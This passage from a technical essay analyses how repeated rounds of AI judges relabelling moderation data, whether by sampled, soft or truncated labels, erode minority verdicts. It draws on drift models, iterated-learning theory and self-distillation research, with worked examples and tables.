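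The size of the majority partly indicates where argmax labels are safe. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the most common answer's accuracy fell almost linearly as it received fewer votes, though a correct answer was often still among the minority. Developers could record argmax labels for near-unanimous items and keep the full distribution for the rest. They would still need human labels on a sample of the near-unanimous items, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

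## Sampled labels across rounds: chance, temperature and truncation

Argmax labels and majority votes push the probability of every minority verdict towards zero. Sampling labels at temperature 1 adds no bias in either direction, so the borderline comment's probability of "harmful" stays at 0.30 on average across runs, however many rounds there are. In a single run the probability changes, because the student learns from the labels that happened to be sampled and the next round starts from what the student learned.

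### Drift at temperature 1

Suppose a judge labels each comment "harmful" with probability 0.30. A student pools ten of these labels, on comments it can't tell apart, and learns the share that are "harmful". Exactly three of the ten labels are "harmful" only 27% of the time. Exactly two are "harmful" 23% of the time, and the student then learns a probability of 0.20. When the student becomes the judge, it samples the next ten labels with that probability, and nothing in the loop corrects it back to 0.30.

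Population geneticists call this kind of change drift. Their standard description of it, the Wright–Fisher model, has a population of $N$ gene copies, and each copy in the next generation is a random pick from the current one. Replacing gene copies with labels gives the relabelling loop. If $p$ is the share of "harmful" in one round and $p'$ is the share in the next, the binomial distribution gives

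$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p') = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The product $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at 70/30, measures how evenly the verdicts are split. Its expected value in the next round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\right) = p(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

On average, each round removes a fraction $1/N$ of the remaining split. The table applies this to a verdict that starts at 0.30. "Typical distance" is the standard deviation of the share around 0.30.

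| Labels pooled ($N$) | Expected $p(1-p)$ after ten rounds | Typical distance from 0.30 after ten rounds | Rounds to halve $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 1 (all of it goes) |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.37 | about 7 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.14 | about 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.05 | about 693 |

Once all the pooled labels agree, the student gives the other verdict a probability of zero, so no later draw can bring it back. Without new data, every chain ends with either "harmful" gone or "harmful" as the only verdict. The share of "harmful" labels is then either 0 or 1, so its average across chains is the probability that "harmful" has taken over. That average stays at 0.30 in every round, so the minority verdict takes over with probability 0.30 and disappears with probability 0.70. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, derive the same result for a chain of coin-toss estimates.

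$N$ doesn't affect those odds, but it determines how long it takes for one verdict to disappear. By a standard approximation, the average wait in rounds is $2N$ times the entropy of the starting split. For a 70/30 split the entropy is 0.61, so the wait is about 12 rounds with ten pooled labels and about 122 with a hundred. A verdict that starts with a share of 0.05 has a 95% chance of disappearing, and the average wait with a hundred labels is only about 40 rounds. Few developers will run 122 rounds, so when $N$ is large, random changes in a verdict's share matter more in practice than its eventual loss.

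These results don't depend much on the details of the copying. *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) applies them to competing words for the same thing. In one model, a speaker remembers $N$ past uses, repeats one at random and stores the new use in place of an old one. Eventually only one word remains. Replacing several memories at a time, or adding more speakers, generally changes only how long this takes. *Structural Drift*, which studies chains of learners like those in the game of Telephone, also attributes changes in the message to fluctuations in finite samples.

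Blythe identifies two changes that do alter the outcome. If speakers sometimes produce a word other than the one they picked, several words can survive indefinitely. And if a word's chance of use is a nonlinear function of its past frequency, the process usually amounts to selection, which favours some words over others. Majority voting and sampling at any temperature other than 1 are both nonlinear in this sense.

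### What sets the number of pooled labels

$N$ is roughly the number of labels per comment multiplied by the number of comments the student treats as alike, so it can be far smaller than the dataset. Training for more epochs doesn't raise $N$, because it reuses the same draws.

The model of plural learning in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* is one extreme. Each noun can take either of two plural markers, and the learner estimates the markers' probabilities separately for every noun. Hearing other nouns doesn't improve the estimate for a given noun, so $N$ is the number of times the learner has heard that noun's plural. A student that memorises each comment separately is in the same position, and with one label per comment its $N$ is 1.

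This affects the two kinds of loss differently. In the collection of 1,000 comments that the judge gives a 0.30 probability of being harmful, each comment gets one sampled label. After one round, a student that memorises every comment can't identify any of them as contested. But the share labelled "harmful" typically ends up within 1.4 percentage points of 30%, and it stays fixed in later rounds.

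A student that pools all 1,000 comments keeps nearly all of the uncertainty about each one, but the dataset's share now drifts randomly each round and is typically 4.6 points away from 30% after ten rounds. With groups of ten comments, the share is typically 3.7 points away, and about two-thirds of the per-comment split is lost. Wider pooling therefore preserves more information about which comments are contested but makes the total somewhat less reliable.

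Drawing more labels per comment helps both students. Ten labels on each of the 1,000 comments would give the memorising student an $N$ of 10 and the pooling student an $N$ of 10,000, but would require ten judge calls per comment in every round.

A student that starts from the judge's weights may move only part of the way towards its new labels. If it moves halfway, the variance that each round adds falls to a quarter, as it would with four times as many labels. Light training therefore slows drift, but it also slows any correction that the labels contain.

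Developers can estimate $N$ by drawing two or more sets of labels from one judge and training a student on each. If the students' probabilities for comments at 0.30 vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $N$ is about $0.21/0.05^2$, or 84. Training is partly random, so it would be wise to also train several students on identical labels and subtract the variance among them before calculating $N$.

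### Temperatures other than 1

Temperature changes the average share. Sampling at temperature $T$ turns the odds $p/(1-p)$ into $(p/(1-p))^{1/T}$. If the student learns the resulting shares accurately, the logarithm of the odds after $n$ rounds is

$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{1}{T^n}\,\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

For the borderline comment, the log-odds of "harmful" start at $\ln(0.30/0.70)$, or −0.85. At $T = 0.7$, one round multiplies the log-odds by 1.43 to give −1.21, a probability of 0.23. Five rounds multiply the starting value by 5.9, the same as a single round at a temperature of 0.17. The next table leaves out drift, so it applies to a student that pools many labels.

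| Temperature | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.230 | 0.078 | 0.006 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.281 | 0.238 | 0.192 | 0.081 |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1.3 | 0.343 | 0.405 | 0.443 | 0.485 |

One round of sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers the 0.30 about as much as a five-vote majority, which lowers it to 0.163. Repeated rounds at any temperature below 1 eventually lead to the argmax result. In the mixed collection from the discussion of argmax labels, sampling at temperature 1 gives 23.4% "harmful" labels and argmax gives 6%. Sampling at 0.7 gives 19.7% in the first round, 14.0% in the third and 9.9% in the fifth.

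Temperatures above 1 move the probabilities of both verdicts towards 0.50, which makes minority verdicts more likely whether or not they are justified. If the judge initially considers a comment harmful with a probability of 0.01, five rounds at a temperature of 1.3 would raise that probability to 0.22. Raising the temperature to protect minority views would thus create disagreement in the labels for comments on which hardly anyone disagrees.

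The effect of a temperature slightly below 1 is hard to notice from one round to the next. At 0.9, the first round lowers a share of 0.30 by 1.9 points, while drift with 100 pooled labels typically moves it 4.6 points up or down. But drift changes direction at random, while the temperature lowers the expected share every round, to 0.08 after ten rounds.

Overconfident students lower the loop's effective temperature, even when the software's temperature is set to 1. If training makes each student's log-odds 10% larger in magnitude than its labels justify, the loop behaves as though it were sampling at temperature 0.91, and ten rounds lower a probability of 0.30 to 0.10. The calibration errors researchers have measured in AI judges are often larger than that. Recalibrating the student against human labels between rounds would reset the effective temperature.

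When developers know the sampling temperature, they can also correct for it directly. A student trained on labels sampled at temperature 0.7 learns log-odds of −1.21 for the borderline comment, and multiplying by 0.7 restores the original −0.85. This works only if the minority verdict appears often enough for the student to estimate its share. It also requires the judge to answer without written reasoning.

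### Truncation

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. The most common method, top-p truncation (also called nucleus sampling), ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose total reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1. With two possible verdicts, a threshold of 0.95 removes the minority verdict whenever its probability is 0.05 or less.

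Truncation does not at first affect the borderline comment, which has a 0.30 probability of being labelled "harmful". At temperature 0.7, that probability falls to 0.23, 0.15 and 0.08 over three rounds and would be 0.03 in the fourth. Software usually applies the temperature before truncation, so the 0.03 is cut to zero and the fourth round produces no "harmful" labels for this comment. Without truncation, the probability would have kept falling gradually.

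Truncation also makes drift end sooner at temperature 1. A label whose share falls to 0.05 disappears in the next round, and one whose share rises to 0.95 becomes the only label left. With a hundred pooled labels, drift ends after about 82 rounds on average instead of about 122. The chance of loss hardly changes, rising from 70% to 72%.

Comments that start near the threshold lose their minority label immediately. In the mixed collection, the judge gives "harmful" a probability of 0.05 on 480 of the 1,000 comments. A threshold of 0.90 removes all 24 "harmful" labels expected from sampling those comments, and the share of the whole collection labelled "harmful" falls from 23.4% to 21.0%. As with argmax labels, this improves the data only if the minority labels were mistakes.

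When a judge chooses among more than two verdicts, truncation can remove several at once. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.91 to "acceptable", 0.05 to "harassment", 0.03 to "hate speech" and 0.01 to "threat". The first two add up to 0.96, so a cumulative threshold of 0.95 removes the other two.

The cut applies to tokens, so spelling also matters. If a judge gives probability 0.94 to "acceptable" and 0.03 each to "harmful" and "Harmful", the cut keeps one spelling of the minority verdict and removes the other, which halves that verdict's share. One can avoid this by restricting the output to the allowed verdicts, adding up the probabilities of each verdict's spellings, and then sampling without truncation. This still keeps out stray tokens.

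### The pull of the student's prior

The calculations so far assume that the student only copies label shares. A real student also has biases from pretraining, which affect its labels again in each round. The theory of this effect comes from research on language. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, uses "iterated learning" to mean people learning a behaviour by observing others who learned it the same way. His examples are mostly languages, which each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one said.

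Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior $P(h)$, which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. For a student model, a hypothesis could be a rule about which comments are harmful, and the data $d$ would be the labels. The learner combines the two into a posterior:

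$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Each learner draws one hypothesis from its posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over successive learners, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis $h$ converges to the prior $P(h)$, whatever data the first learner saw.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose the current learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data it generates then have probability $P(d) = \sum_h P(d \mid h)P(h)$, and the next learner arrives at $h$ with probability

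$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible datasets under $h$ add up to one. If the hypotheses in one round follow the prior, those in the next round therefore do too. The chain approaches the prior from any starting point as long as every hypothesis remains reachable, which is a standard result for Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. The distance to the prior shrinks geometrically. Griffiths and Kalish also recognised the procedure as Gibbs sampling, a statistical method for drawing from complicated distributions.

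Their intuitive explanation is that the original data enter the chain once, while the prior enters at every step. Suppose a student's prior has the weight of ten imaginary labels, one of them "harmful". If the student is trained on $N$ labels with a share $p$ of "harmful", its expected estimate is $(Np + 1)/(N + 10)$. With ten labels per round, the 0.30 falls on average to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125 over the first three rounds. After ten rounds, the average is 0.18 with a hundred labels per round and 0.28 with a thousand. More labels per round slow the fall, but the average approaches 0.10 in all three chains.

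A prior can also keep a minority verdict from vanishing permanently. *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) models learners who estimate how often each of two words names an object. Their prior is equivalent to adding $\alpha/2$ imaginary uses of each word. In one version, the learner's estimate is the posterior mean, $(x + \alpha/2)/(N + \alpha)$, after $x$ uses of a word among $N$. The paper shows that this version matches the Wright–Fisher model with mutation, so a lost word can return.

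With $\alpha = 1$, their formula adds half a count to each verdict, like the correction for repeated queries. Applying it in every round slowly moves the expected share of "harmful" from the judge's original value toward 0.5. After ten rounds, the expected share rises from 0.30 to 0.42 with ten labels per round, and to 0.32 with a hundred. In the long run with ten labels per round, almost all shares between 0 and 1 are about equally likely. Neither verdict is permanently lost, but the share no longer reflects how many readers originally held each one.

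Reali and Griffiths then ran chains of human learners. A single generation showed no obvious preference for using one word consistently, but the preference was very clear after a few generations. Similarly, comparing one student with its judge can miss a bias that would dominate after several rounds of relabelling.

### Learners who choose the likeliest hypothesis

The theorem's result changes if learners pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. Griffiths and Kalish compared both ways of choosing in a small example that is easy to restate in terms of labels. In the labelling version, two rules agree on half of all comments. Each learner sees one labelled comment, 5% of labels are wrong, and rule 1 has a prior probability of 0.60.

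Learners who sample from the posterior end up with rule 1 60% of the time, compared with about 95% for learners who choose the most likely rule. The difference comes mainly from comments on which the rules agree, since these carry no information about which rule is right. Given such a comment, a learner who samples picks rule 1 with probability 0.60, while one who chooses the most likely rule always picks it. For learners who choose the most likely rule, any prior for rule 1 between 0.50 and 0.95 would give the same 95%.

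Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, showed that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths give an example in a conference paper of the same title. Their artificial languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, and a fully regular language puts all the meanings in one class. Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, and the prior favours them only slightly, so their combined prior probability is 2.3%. When learners chose the most likely language, the regular languages' combined probability rose to 58% with ten examples per learner, 70% with six and 84% with three.

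Less data led to more exaggeration because more languages fitted the examples about equally well, and the choice between them depended on the prior. For sampling learners, the amount of data affects only the speed of convergence. In a lecture from his course *Simulating Language*, Kirby concludes that strong patterns in languages do not prove strong innate preferences. Likewise, if nearly all of a judge's verdicts come out one way after many rounds, its original preference may have been slight.

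Sampling and choosing the likeliest hypothesis are two ends of one scale. If a learner raises each posterior probability to a power $r$, rescales and then draws, $r = 1$ gives sampling, and a very large $r$ gives the likeliest hypothesis. This is the temperature formula with $T = 1/r$, applied to hypotheses. In the example with two labelling rules it gives these results:

| Exponent $r$ | Equivalent temperature | Long-run probability of rule 1 |
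|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.95 |

The exponent, however, strengthens whichever hypothesis the prior favours, while a label temperature below 1 strengthens whichever verdict the judge currently ranks first, even if the student has no preference of its own. With a prior of 0.50 for each rule, the long-run figure would stay at 0.50 for every value of $r$, but labels sampled at temperature 0.7 would still remove the 0.30.

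Developers set the label temperature, but the exponent depends on how the student learns. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can be interpreted as choosing the most likely hypothesis. If that is right, recording sampled labels doesn't make the student a sampling learner. The labels would keep the expected share steady, but the training would exaggerate any preference left over from pretraining.

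### Where neural networks depart from the theorem

The convergence theorem relies on conditions that relabelling loops meet only in part.

| Condition | Relabelling loops |
|---|---|
| All learners have the same prior | Roughly true if each student starts from the same pretrained model, false if it starts from the last judge's weights |
| Learners know how the data arose | False if the judge samples at another temperature or truncates and the student trains as if it hadn't |
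| Learners follow Bayes' rule and draw from the posterior | Training produces one set of weights and follows Bayes' rule at best approximately |
| Every hypothesis stays reachable | False once a verdict's probability reaches zero |
| Data come only from the previous learner | False if developers add fresh human labels |

The starting weights are probably the easiest condition to control. If each student starts from the previous judge, what that judge learned in earlier rounds becomes part of the student's prior, and the loop has no fixed distribution to converge to. Starting every student from the same pretrained model keeps the prior fixed, so developers can at least measure it, for instance by having the model label the comments before it is trained on any labels.

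Whether drift or the prior determines the final outcome depends on whether every verdict remains reachable. A student that copies shares exactly can lose a verdict permanently, and which one it loses depends on the starting share and on chance. But if the student has even a small tendency to produce every verdict, the starting shares eventually stop affecting its labels. Experiments on language models have found both kinds of behaviour.

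### Tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains of prompts with GPT-4 without changing its weights. In the coin task, they gave GPT-4 the results of ten tosses and asked it to predict how many heads would come up in another hundred. They used its answer as the coin's bias, simulated ten new tosses and repeated the question. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1, starting from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads.

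The estimates gradually moved until most chains were near 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as GPT-4's prior about coins and noted that people produce a similar pattern. They had comparable success with causal judgements and with everyday quantities such as lifespans and baking times.

Drift is a simpler possible explanation of the coin result. A model with no prior about coins could just repeat the share it saw, predicting 30 heads in 100 flips after seeing 3 in 10. The chain would then be a Wright–Fisher process with $N = 10$, and 12 rounds would reduce the expected $p(1-p)$ to 28% of its starting value, enough to leave most chains at or near $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. Cui and Yu raised this objection and called the result of such a chain a "false prior".

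They proposed a test that separates the two explanations. If a prior is at work, chains from different starting points should end up with the same distribution. If the model copies, the proportion of chains that end at 1 should equal the starting share. They ran the coin task on six models at temperature 1 with starting counts from 0 to 10 heads:

- GPT-4o mini behaved like a copier. The proportion of its chains that ended at all heads rose in line with the starting share, as the formula predicts.
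- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B reached the same distribution from every start. Both Claude models settled around one half, and Llama leaned towards few heads.
- GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads. It avoided predicting zero heads, so chains could leave that end but not the other. Gemma-2-2B avoided the opposite extreme.

GPT-4o's result has an uncomfortable parallel in moderation. A judge might reproduce label shares accurately but always give "harmful" at least a small probability. In a closed loop with small $N$, this would eventually lead it to label whole groups of comments as harmful, even though its labels in any single round would look accurate.

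On another task, predicting how long a man of a given age will live, all six models converged to similar distributions from different starts. Whether a model copies or applies a prior therefore depends on the question as well as the model. The evidence covers only older models and two tasks, and the chains ran through prompts instead of training. Developers could still apply the same test to relabelling by starting several loops on the same comments, with 10%, 30% and 50% labelled "harmful", and checking whether the shares converge.

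Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained the models' weights, which is closer to relabelling. Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety in models that learn from their own output. The researchers started with 50,000 human-written passages and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, over ten generations. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. Starting from the original model each time kept the prior constant, as the theorem requires.

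They report that rare constructions disappeared before common ones, and that the relation between frequency and loss closely matched data from people. They also measured how consistently similar meanings took similar forms, which rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Simple loss of variety would predict only a decline, so they see the early rise as a sign of iterated learning. The early rise also appeared when they started from artificially regular text, which had little noise for the first generations to remove.

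The loss of rare constructions is weaker evidence for the theory, because the sampling settings would remove rare forms first even if pretraining had left no bias. The default settings were a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p threshold of 0.95. For a choice between two verdicts, those settings alone would reduce a probability of 0.30 to 0.07 in five rounds and to zero in the sixth. These figures don't apply directly to text generation, which involves many choices per passage.

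Guo and colleagues also tried keeping only 70% of the passages in each generation. The link between meaning and form stayed consistent when they kept the passages that a larger model scored highest on question answering, logical coherence and summarisation, but not when they chose passages at random. The filter worked because a passage can succeed or fail at conveying its content. Verdicts on contested comments can't be tested this way, so a similar filter would probably discard the minority verdicts.

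## Soft labels across rounds

If a student reproduces its soft labels exactly, the borderline comment's 0.30 is still 0.30 after any number of rounds, because nothing is sampled and so the label cannot drift. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student does reproduce the labels exactly. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) makes the same point about squared error. If a model fits its targets perfectly, the next model trains on the same targets, and every later round produces the same model. The judge's mistakes also persist. If half of all readers would call the comment harmful, its label should be 0.50 but stays at 0.30.

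Real students miss their targets slightly. Some of the misses are random, because training depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. If these misses typically move a comment's probability by 0.02 in either direction per round, ten rounds move it by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{10}$, or 0.06. Sampling with a hundred pooled labels moves it by about 0.14 over the same rounds. Misses that go in the same direction every round add up to a larger error. They can come from a student's confidence, from the way training smooths out differences between comments, and from the format in which developers store the probabilities.

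### Confidence errors that compound

Suppose each student's log-odds are $a$ times as large as those in its labels. After $n$ rounds, the log-odds are $a^n$ times their original size. This has the same effect on the average as sampling at temperature $1/a$ in every round. The table shows how a probability of 0.30 changes.

| Factor per round ($a$) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
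|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.318 | 0.377 | 0.427 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1.05 | 0.291 | 0.253 | 0.201 |
| 1.10 | 0.283 | 0.203 | 0.100 |
| 1.20 | 0.266 | 0.108 | 0.005 |

Soft labels can therefore lose minority verdicts too. A factor of 1.05 lowers the minority verdict's probability of 0.30 by less than one percentage point in the first round, which few developers would notice, but by a third over ten rounds.

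This problem differs from the overconfidence that calibration tests have found in AI judges. An overconfident first judge gives "harmful" too little probability once. Exact soft labels would pass that error on without enlarging it, so it grows only if each student adds its own error.

Common training recipes can make students' probabilities drift from the original judge's. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) gives the usual distillation loss as a weighted sum of a term for hard labels and a term for the teacher's probabilities. Contested comments have no agreed correct label, so developers might use the judge's argmax label in the first term. If the judge gives "harmful" a probability of 0.30 and the first term has a weight of 0.1, the combined target for "harmful" is $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.27$. Each further round multiplies the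 probability by 0.9 again, so it reaches 0.18 after five rounds and 0.10 after ten.

Temperature can cause an error in the other direction. Hinton and colleagues had raised the temperature for both teacher and student, but Zhang and Sabuncu raised it only for the teacher, so their students learned flattened probabilities. This improved calibration in their experiments, presumably because the networks had been too confident. At a temperature of 2, however, it halves the log-odds each round, so the 0.30 rises to 0.40 after one round and 0.45 after two.

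Developers can estimate $a$ by plotting the student's log-odds against the judge's on comments that neither model trained on, then taking the slope of the best-fitting line. Dividing the student's log-odds by this slope before the next round stops the error from compounding. However, smoothing tends to make the student score some kinds of comment too high and others too low, and a single slope cannot correct that.

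### Fewer patterns in every round

Training normally includes some form of regularisation, a preference for simpler or smoother functions that stops a model from fitting noise in its data. Mobahi and colleagues worked out what happens in self-distillation, where a model trains repeatedly on its own predictions with the same architecture and items each time. The networks that Furlanello and colleagues retrained were an early example.

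In their analysis, each round finds the smoothest function whose average squared error on the current targets is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. The solution is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called basis functions. Broad patterns describe many items at once, and fine patterns describe differences between similar items. After $t$ rounds, training has multiplied the weight of pattern $k$ by

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{d_k}{d_k + c_i}$$

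where $d_k$ is larger for patterns that the regularisation penalises less, typically the broad ones, and $c_i$ is the strength of the regularisation in round $i$. Each factor is below 1, so every pattern shrinks, but those with small $d_k$ shrink faster. If one round keeps 90% of a broad pattern and 50% of a fine one, five such rounds keep 59% and 3%, and ten keep 35% and 0.1%.

For comments, a broad pattern might be that explicit threats are harmful, while a fine one might be that a certain nickname is an insult on one forum and friendly everywhere else. A judge needs fine patterns to recognise many contested comments, and repeated smoothing removes them before the broad ones.

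The process cannot go on forever. Once the targets are so small that a flat zero already meets the error tolerance, zero is the smoothest solution and every later round repeats it. Mobahi and colleagues prove a minimum number of rounds before this collapse:

$$\frac{r - 1}{\kappa}$$

Here $r$ is the typical size of the original labels divided by the typical error that training tolerates, and $\kappa$ is the largest $d_k$ divided by the smallest. If the labels are ten times the tolerated error and $\kappa$ is 3, at least three rounds are safe. In an illustration with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the second fit was better than the first, later ones were too flat, and the solution collapsed after the fourth.

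They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 over about ten rounds, repeating each chain ten times. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined. This happened with both squared error and cross-entropy, although the theory covers only squared error. Training on the original labels and stopping early at the same training loss did not give the same test accuracy, so self-distillation is not equivalent to early stopping.

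In an appendix, Mobahi and colleagues replaced the soft predictions with argmax labels in every round. The networks fitted their training data closely, so only a small fraction of the labels changed. Accuracy still improved, which surprised them, and they suggested a link to learning from noisy labels. Das and colleagues' later proof about retraining on hard predictions supports that explanation. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what happens to minority verdicts. Chains of soft labels and chains of argmax labels can both become more accurate, but only the argmax chain sets the 0.30 to zero in its first round.

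### An average over similar comments

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, describe the same smoothing as an average over labels, and their formula gives the whole distribution. They consider a classifier that trains only its last layer, with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. After $t$ rounds, its output for an item is

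$$q^{(t)} = s^t\, y + (g^t - s^t)\,\bar{y} + (1 - g^t)\,u$$

where $y$ is the item's own original label, $\bar{y}$ is the average original label of the items in its class, and $u$ is an even split over all verdicts. The constants $s$ and $g$ lie between 0 and 1, with $s$ smaller than $g$, and depend on the penalty and on how similar the items are. The derivation assumes that all items of one class are equally similar to each other, that the labels are balanced between classes, and that the logits are small enough to replace the softmax with a straight line. Numerical solutions without the straight-line approximation gave nearly the same results.

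Suppose that the borderline comment belongs to a group of similar comments whose labels average 0.15 for "harmful", and that $s = 0.7$ and $g = 0.98$. The table shows the weight on each part.

| Round | Own label (0.30) | Group average (0.15) | Even split (0.50) | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.736 | 0.096 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.789 | 0.183 | 0.22 |
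| 50 | 0.000 | 0.364 | 0.636 | 0.37 |

The student loses the information in the comment's own label before it loses the group's average. By the tenth round, it retains almost no information about this comment except which group it belongs to.

This averaging is useful if the original labels were single sampled verdicts. In a group where 30% of comments happened to get "harmful", ten rounds with the same constants would leave those comments at 0.36 and the others at 0.33. The student has replaced the zeros and ones with labels close to the group's true split, without any more calls to the original judge.

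Jeong and Chung's main theorem is about accuracy, so the 30% count as mistakes. With these constants, the student's top choice is right for every item from the fourth round on. In moderation, the same result means that "acceptable" ranks first on every comment in the group. The minority verdict still has some probability, but a developer who looks only at top verdicts would conclude that it had disappeared.

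In their CIFAR-100 test with 80% of the training labels wrong, accuracy rose from 42.7% for the first model to 44.8%, 44.9% and 45.3% for the next three. Retraining once on refined labels, which gave a probability of one half to each of the teacher's top two classes, reached 47.5%. That refinement would be useless for a judge with only two verdicts, because every comment would be labelled 50/50.

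### Blurring towards the dataset's average

The even split appears in Jeong and Chung's formula because their classes are balanced. In most moderation data "harmful" is rare, and the end point then depends on the constant term in the student's log-odds. If training penalises that constant like any other weight, strong smoothing pulls comments towards 0.50. Usually the constant is free. Raising it moves the log-odds of all comments together, and the gradient for each comment is the student's probability minus the target, so the loss can be at its minimum only if

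$$\sum_i (q_i - y_i) = 0$$

The student's average probability on its training comments then equals the average in its labels. The overall share of "harmful" therefore stays the same in each round, however much training blurs the differences between individual comments.

Suppose the share is 0.10 and each round moves every comment's soft label a tenth of the way towards that mean. After $n$ rounds, the borderline comment's label is $0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.9^n$. The next table uses an invented collection of 1,000 comments.

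| Comments | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clearly acceptable | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 150 borderline | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 50 probably harmful | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Average probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comments with "harmful" ranked first | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A team estimating how much harmful material the site carries would still get the right answer, but one that sends doubtful comments to human reviewers would do worse each round, because the gap between a borderline comment and a clearly acceptable one has shrunk from 0.275 to 0.096.

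The second team could in principle restore the starting values by stretching the gaps by a factor of 2.9, since every comment has kept its rank. In real training, however, random errors also accumulate. At 0.02 per round, they would reach about 0.04 per comment after ten rounds, nearly half of the remaining gap, and stretching would enlarge them too. Real blurring also changes the ranking, because fine patterns fade faster than broad ones.

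From the fourth round on, "harmful" ranks first on none of the comments, although its average probability has not changed. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, found a related problem in linear classifiers that separate two overlapping clouds of points. When one class was rarer, the penalty on the weights shrank them in each round but did not shrink the constant. The constant came to dominate, so the classifier tended to put most points into a single class. Fixing the constant at its first-round value largely prevented this. They measured classification error, which this kind of blurring raises even when the total share is correct.

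One experiment seems to contradict the idea that soft labels blur over repeated rounds. Zhang and Sabuncu ran ten generations of self-distillation on CIFAR-100 and measured the networks' predictions on the training images. Average confidence fell over the generations, as expected, but confidence varied more from image to image, whereas blurring towards a common mean should make it vary less. Test accuracy generally improved, and so did the likelihood of the correct labels, which depends on the probabilities as well as the top choice.

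The starting point probably explains the difference. Zhang and Sabuncu's first network learned from hard labels, and such networks tend to give nearly every training image a probability close to 1 for its labelled class, so there was little variation to remove. Averaging over similar images lowers the probability for unusual images more than for typical ones, which creates differences that the hard labels lacked. A loop that starts from a judge's soft labels already has such differences, so it has less to gain from the early rounds and could reach the blurring stage sooner, though Zhang and Sabuncu did not test that case.

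### Storing part of the distribution

With two verdicts, a soft label is a single number and needs no compression. Storage becomes a problem when a judge has many possible verdicts, or when the student learns the judge's full distribution over next tokens, for example to imitate its written reasoning. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi et al., 2025) estimates that storing Llama 3's full distributions for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes. The usual way to save space is to keep only the $K$ most likely options.

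Suppose a judge gives "acceptable" 0.62, "harassment" 0.20, "hate speech" 0.10, "threat" 0.05 and "self-harm" 0.03, and the developers keep the top three. These add up to 0.92. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient for option $i$ becomes

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in K} t_j\Big)\, q_i - t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the stored probability (zero for options outside the top $K$) and $q_i$ is the student's. It reaches zero when $q_i = t_i / 0.92$, so the student learns 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 for the three stored verdicts and pushes "threat" and "self-harm" towards zero. This happens whether or not the developers rescale the stored numbers. An argmax label is the extreme case, with $K = 1$.

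If the student fits these targets exactly, keeping only the top three verdicts removes verdicts from a comment's label only in the first round. Across a dataset, a verdict keeps some probability only on comments where it ranks in the top three. A verdict that always ranks fourth or fifth is lost completely, even if it accounts for 5% of the probability overall.

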